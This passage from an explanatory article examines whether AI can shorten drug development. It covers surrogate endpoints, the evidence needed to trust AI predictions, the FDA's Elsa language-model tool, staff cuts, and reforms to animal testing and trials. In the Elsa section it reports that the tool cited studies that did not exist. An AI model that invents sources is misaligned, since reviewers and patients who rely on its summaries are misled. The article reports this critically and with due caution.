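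The FDA had reason to be careful because an earlier trial had found that fluoride made bones denser without preventing fractures. The new bone was brittle. Other osteoporosis drugs do not alter the chemistry of bone in this way, and the pooled data showed that larger gains in density generally went with fewer fractures.

AI could have done the analysis much faster, but it could not have made companies share their data. It might also discover new surrogates, but researchers would then have to collect evidence that changing the new marker changes what happens to patients. The Institute for Progress thinks this could take several decades under the current system. Amodei's hope for surrogate endpoints in ageing faces the same problem, because someone has to follow people for long enough to find out whether the marker is valid.

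Shorter trials could also attract more investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA relied on surrogate endpoints for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers but only about half in solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private investment. The two kinds of cancer differ in other ways, but the researchers attributed the investment gap to the time it takes to bring a drug to market. They estimated that cutting this time by one year would increase investment by 7% to 23%. Teslo expects that if AI produces better drugs for every disease while some trials stay slow, companies will favour the diseases with quick endpoints.

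But a poor surrogate can get a useless drug approved. In June 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Dawoud, Naci and colleagues point out in *Raising the bar for using surrogate endpoints in drug regulation* that earlier studies had shown that reducing amyloid did not reliably delay mental decline. The manufacturer, Biogen, dropped the drug in 2024 without having clearly shown that it helped patients. Another drug that clears amyloid, lecanemab, did slow decline by about 27% over 18 months in a large trial. The marker therefore had some value, but regulators could not use it to tell how much a particular drug would help.

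Surrogates have a poor record in cancer too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* describes a review of 15 FDA studies that checked surrogates for cancer drugs. Only one found a strong link between a surrogate and how long patients lived.

Even with a good surrogate, a smaller trial provides less evidence about safety. In a bone density trial of 500 people, about 250 would take the new drug. If none of them suffered a particular harm, that harm could still affect as many as 1 patient in 83. A trial that small would probably have missed the strokes that ended odanacatib's development, so the FDA might still ask for more patients than are needed to show the benefit.

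### Can AI learn without trials?

Teslo also doubts that, without many more human trials, AI can design drugs that are almost certain to work. Developers train most of today's systems on data from cells and animals. To improve, AI needs data from people, which come mainly from trials, so progress depends on how quickly researchers can run them. Teslo therefore emphasizes small early trials, where researchers learn how a drug behaves in the body, and proposes looser rules for starting them, like those in Australia.

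A reader who commented on Teslo's article at Asimov Press objects that this describes today's AI, while Amodei means a far more capable one. The reader argues that such an AI would need no more data than human researchers do, and that it might invent faster ways to get data, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs. The reader adds that trials might take only a couple of years if the AI could cure a disease in a system 100 times faster than a trial, with 99% certainty that the cure would work in people. Another reader answers that even the mathematician John von Neumann would have been no better at discovering drugs than an average pharmaceutical scientist today. The first reader replies that von Neumann helped to invent the computer, which has since helped scientists find countless drugs.

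The reader is right that Teslo's argument assumes researchers will keep learning about drugs in roughly the way they do now. But someone would have to test a claim of 99% certainty. By the rule of three, that would take about 300 correct predictions in a row, each checked against results in people. The FDA approves only about 50 new drugs a year, although predictions about failed drugs would also count. Developers could start by testing the AI on past trials, provided that it had not seen the results in training.

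The predictions would also have to hold for new kinds of treatment, since a model that was right about 300 variations on familiar drugs might still be wrong about a new way of treating Alzheimer's disease. The model would have to predict harms as well as benefits, including harms to parts of the body the drug was never meant to affect. Epstein and Niazi insist on checking such models against what happens to patients, not just against other models.

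But they do not think regulators should demand a full set of trials for every drug. For biosimilars, which are near copies of biological drugs, laboratory comparisons can sometimes answer the remaining questions, and the FDA increasingly accepts that another effectiveness trial may be unnecessary. Simulations could gain acceptance in a similar way. The FDA might first let a model choose the dose for a Phase 3 trial, because the trial would probably reveal a bad choice. Letting a model replace the Phase 3 trial would require much stronger evidence, because a mistake would be discovered only once patients were taking the approved drug.

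## How much time have the FDA's AI tools and reforms saved?

No measured evidence yet shows that the FDA's AI tools and reforms have brought drugs to patients sooner. Since 2025 the agency has given its staff an AI tool, started to replace animal tests and proposed several ways to speed up trials, but most of the trial reforms are still drafts or pilots. Reviews took about as long in 2025 as in earlier years, although the agency had far fewer people to do them.

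### Elsa

In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). Staff use it to summarise side-effect reports, compare drug labels, write code and review trial plans. In its launch announcement, the FDA claimed that Elsa was already shortening scientific evaluations, but gave no figures.

In July 2025, news reports revealed that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. Wagner reports in *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, replied that any large language model can do this, that staff did not have to use Elsa and that it would improve. Jeremy Walsh, then the chief AI officer, had told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that Elsa could invent sources unless staff made it work from a set of documents and cite them. Even a real citation does not guarantee an accurate summary,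 so reviewers still have to check the cited document.

The FDA released Elsa 4.0 in May 2026, together with HALO, a platform that joins more than 40 of the agency's data systems. Staff previously had to find documents and load them into Elsa, but can now use Elsa to search the agency's data directly. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, expects this to save time on some tasks, but warns that one error could now spread through a whole review. Finding and correcting such errors might make reviews longer. The FDA has also switched Elsa's model from Claude, made by Amodei's company, to Google's Gemini.

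Wagner reports an FDA claim that tasks which used to take reviewers two to three days now take six minutes. Even if the claim is true, each task is only a small part of a review. If a review included ten such tasks, each of which used to take two and a half working days, Elsa would save about 25 working days, or five weeks. The drug would reach patients five weeks earlier only if everyone else had been waiting for those tasks. But doctors, chemists and statisticians examine different parts of an application at the same time, and they sometimes wait for the company to answer questions. Even the full five weeks would cut the 7.2 years from first human test to approval by only about 1%.

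Most of the other published figures measure how widely staff use AI. More than 70% of FDA employees use Elsa, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Congress in April 2026 that over 90% of reviewers use AI tools. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* mentions an official's estimate that AI has made the agency about 85% more efficient at handling freedom-of-information requests. That may free up staff, but it does not speed up any particular drug. Officials say AI makes no regulatory decisions today, though they would not rule it out in future.

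### Review times and staff cuts

The FDA's drug centre approved 46 new drugs in 2025, close to its ten-year average of 47. It approved 44 of them by their target dates, according to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). Endpoints News looked at 53 new drugs and biological products approved that year and found that most reviews took the usual six to ten months. Only two took more than 12 months after the FDA accepted the application, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*.

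These figures leave out drugs that were still waiting for a decision. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets used a broader count and found more delays. The FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an earlier average of 4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. RBC blamed staff shortages, leadership changes and a backlog of factory inspections.

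According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, 68% of standard applications were approved on the first attempt, up from 56% a year earlier and the highest share in ten years. This could save time, because a company that fails on the first attempt has to resubmit and wait again. But Elsa probably contributed little to the improvement. Companies submitted these applications between October 2023 and September 2024, so most of the decisions were due before Elsa's launch.

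The steady review times are more impressive given the staff losses. RAPS reports that the drug centre lost a net 1,093 employees in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, after gaining 259 the year before. Elsa may have helped the remaining reviewers keep up, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much. Reviewers also work towards fixed target dates, so if Elsa saves them time, they may use it on other applications instead of deciding earlier.

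The departures may have caused delays that review times do not show. In BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), eight leaders of companies and institutions with drugs in trials complained that the FDA had become slower and gave worse advice on early and mid-stage development. Small companies suffered most. But by its own figures, the FDA was meeting 24 of its 31 goals for meetings and other procedures in fiscal year 2025, about the same share as the year before (25 of 32).

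The agency has been rebuilding its staff. It had about 2,200 open positions in mid-2026, according to PharmaVoice, and just over 1,000 in November, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). New employees will need time to gain the experience lost when managers took early retirement.

The FDA has also lost the people who led its AI programme. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Walsh has left too. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, insisted that AI remained a priority (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*), but he is now leaving as well. Sara Brenner will take over, again only as acting commissioner, after the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent post in November. Some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

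Makary's most direct attempt to shorten reviews was the "national priority voucher" scheme, which aimed to cut them from 10–12 months to one or two. If it had worked for every drug, it would have saved most of a year on each review. Its first approval allowed a company to relaunch Augmentin XR, a version of an old antibiotic. The FDA has since shelved the scheme. According to Liu, the agency also appears to have paused publishing its rejection letters, from which other companies could learn why applications fail.

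### Animal tests

In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years. The plan starts with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that attach to a specific target in the body, and will later extend to other drugs. Companies could replace animal studies with computer models that predict toxicity, or with tests on human cells grown in the laboratory or on organoids, small clusters of cells that imitate an organ. The FDA also wants to use more safety data from people who have already taken a drug in other countries.

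Antibodies are a sensible place to start, because many of them act on human proteins that work differently in animals. In 2006, six volunteers in London received an antibody called TGN1412, which had seemed safe in monkeys at a dose 500 times higher. All six became critically ill within hours, though they survived. The developers' tests on human cells hadn't revealed the danger either. Researchers later reproduced the reaction in human blood cells, but only by changing how they exposed the cells to the antibody, so the new methods need careful checking too.

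In December 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that would let developers of many antibodies shorten or skip six-month toxicity studies in monkeys. In June 2026 it announced a broader effort to spare companies unnecessary animal tests, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026).

Laboratory and animal work takes 31.2 months on average, according to Sertkaya and colleagues. If the new methods removed six of those months, the time from laboratory to approval would fall by about 5%, from 117 months to 111. Human trials would take as long as before, because a toxicity test cannot show whether a drug helps patients.

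Dropping a six-month monkey study may save less than six months. Companies need only fairly short animal studies before the first human trial, and they often run the longest ones during early human trials. Dropping a long study saves money and animals, but it saves time only if the company would otherwise have had to wait for the result. The FDA does not appear to have published any measurement of the time its plan has saved.

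### Reforms to the trials themselves

The FDA has also proposed changes to how companies start trials, report their results and prove that a drug works.

| Reform | What it affects | Claimed saving | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time monitoring (April 2026) | Reporting of trial results | Data in days instead of months | Two trials under way; FDA planned a wider pilot for summer 2026 |
| AI pilot for early trials | Early trials | No figure | Proposal |
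| One pivotal trial with supporting evidence (June 2026) | Phase 3 | No figure | Draft guidance; comments closed in September 2026 |
| Clearer requirements for early trials (June 2026) | Preparation for Phase 1 | 6 to 12 months | Announced under Operation TrialBlazer |
| Expedited IND pilot (September 2026) | Time from preparing an IND to the first human trial | No figure | FDA aims to choose participants by 18 December 2026 |

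In most trials, hospitals send data to the drug company, which analyses them before reporting to the FDA. AstraZeneca and Amgen are now testing a faster method, in which software from Paradigm Health looks for important events in patients' electronic records and sends them to both the drug company and the FDA. Paradigm's chief executive says this takes days instead of months. HHS, the US health department, published a long list of comments praising the idea, though analysts at Evercore ISI, also on the list, called it a logical next step "rather than a major step-change".

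Real-time data could shorten the gaps between trials, which have been getting longer, and let researchers notice harm sooner, but it does not change how long each patient has to take the drug before the result is clear. The proposed AI pilot is less developed. Companies and academics have asked the FDA to explain what it wants the pilot to achieve and to set specific goals, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

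### Starting the first trial sooner

Operation TrialBlazer is an HHS programme that aims to bring early trials back to the United States. HHS forecasts that clearer FDA requirements could shorten the timeline for early trials by six to 12 months. This estimate does not cover the Expedited IND pilot. Kennedy has suggested that the whole programme could halve the time it takes to run trials, which would require much more than a quicker start to Phase 1.

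In the Expedited IND pilot, companies work with outside experts, such as academic medical centres, to prepare their applications. The FDA reviews each part when it is ready instead of waiting for the whole file. An ethics board would normally review the trial at the same time, whereas today its review often comes after the FDA's. These changes could matter more than a quicker decision on the finished application, because the FDA already has only 30 days to block a trial.

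Most of the delay comes before and after those 30 days. According to Nguyen, in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, companies take more than a year on average to get from their planning meeting with the FDA to a final IND. Because of ethics reviews and hospital contracts, Phase 1 often doesn't start until two years after that meeting. As of October, the FDA had not decided how to measure whether the pilot shortens this time.

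Australia avoids much of the delay because its national regulator does not assess the data before most early trials. Instead, an ethics committee reviews the plan and the company notifies the regulator. The company can learn how its drug behaves in people before preparing an American IND, which it still needs to run later trials in the United States. The drawback is that safety depends heavily on the ethics committee, which needs enough expertise to judge an unfamiliar kind of drug.

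China has also become much faster, and it overtook the United States in its share of the world's Phase 1 trials in 2021. Nguyen contrasts the two years in the United States, counted from the planning meeting, with a Chinese rule that companies must start a trial within 12 weeks of submitting their application. But if preparing the American application takes a little over a year, the American delay after submission is just under a year, and the gap between the countries is at most about nine months. The two-year figure is also unclear, because the FDA (2026) writes that first-in-human trials may take up to two years "to complete", which would include the trial itself.

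Saving nine months is still worthwhile, especially for a company that needs several attempts to find a drug that works. In its 2027 budget request, the FDA asked Congress to create a permanent faster route for INDs. Some members of Congress favor a different response to Chinese competition. They want to stop the agency from considering certain trial data from China, which could slow down companies that rely on such data.

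### One pivotal trial instead of two

The FDA has traditionally expected two successful pivotal trials. Under its draft guidance of June 2026, one good trial with supporting evidence would be enough in many cases. This partly confirms what already happens. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that since 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval has been one.

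Dropping the second trial would save less time than that trial takes, because companies often run both at once. It would mainly speed up recruitment. If two trials compete for the same patients and take 18 months to fill, one trial alone might fill in nine months, but follow-up would take just as long.

The second trial protects patients against approvals due to luck. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% (1 in 40) chance of appearing beneficial in one trial. The chance of this happening in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. A single trial could offer the same protection if the FDA demanded a much more convincing result. But this would raise the number 7.85 in the earlier formula for trial size to about 16.6, so the trial would need roughly twice as many patients and most of the saving would disappear.

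The stricter standard would hardly matter for the drugs that Amodei has in mind. If a drug cut deaths within a year from 50% to 10%, a trial would need 36 patients per group instead of 17. The draft guidance is riskier for drugs with small effects, because one lucky trial could lead to an approval. Supporting evidence, such as results from a closely related drug, can reduce that risk, but its strength will vary.

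A single trial also gives researchers fewer chances to find side effects, so more of the evidence has to come after approval. But Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many of the post-approval studies the FDA had ordered were behind schedule or overdue. A company has less reason to hurry once it is selling its drug.
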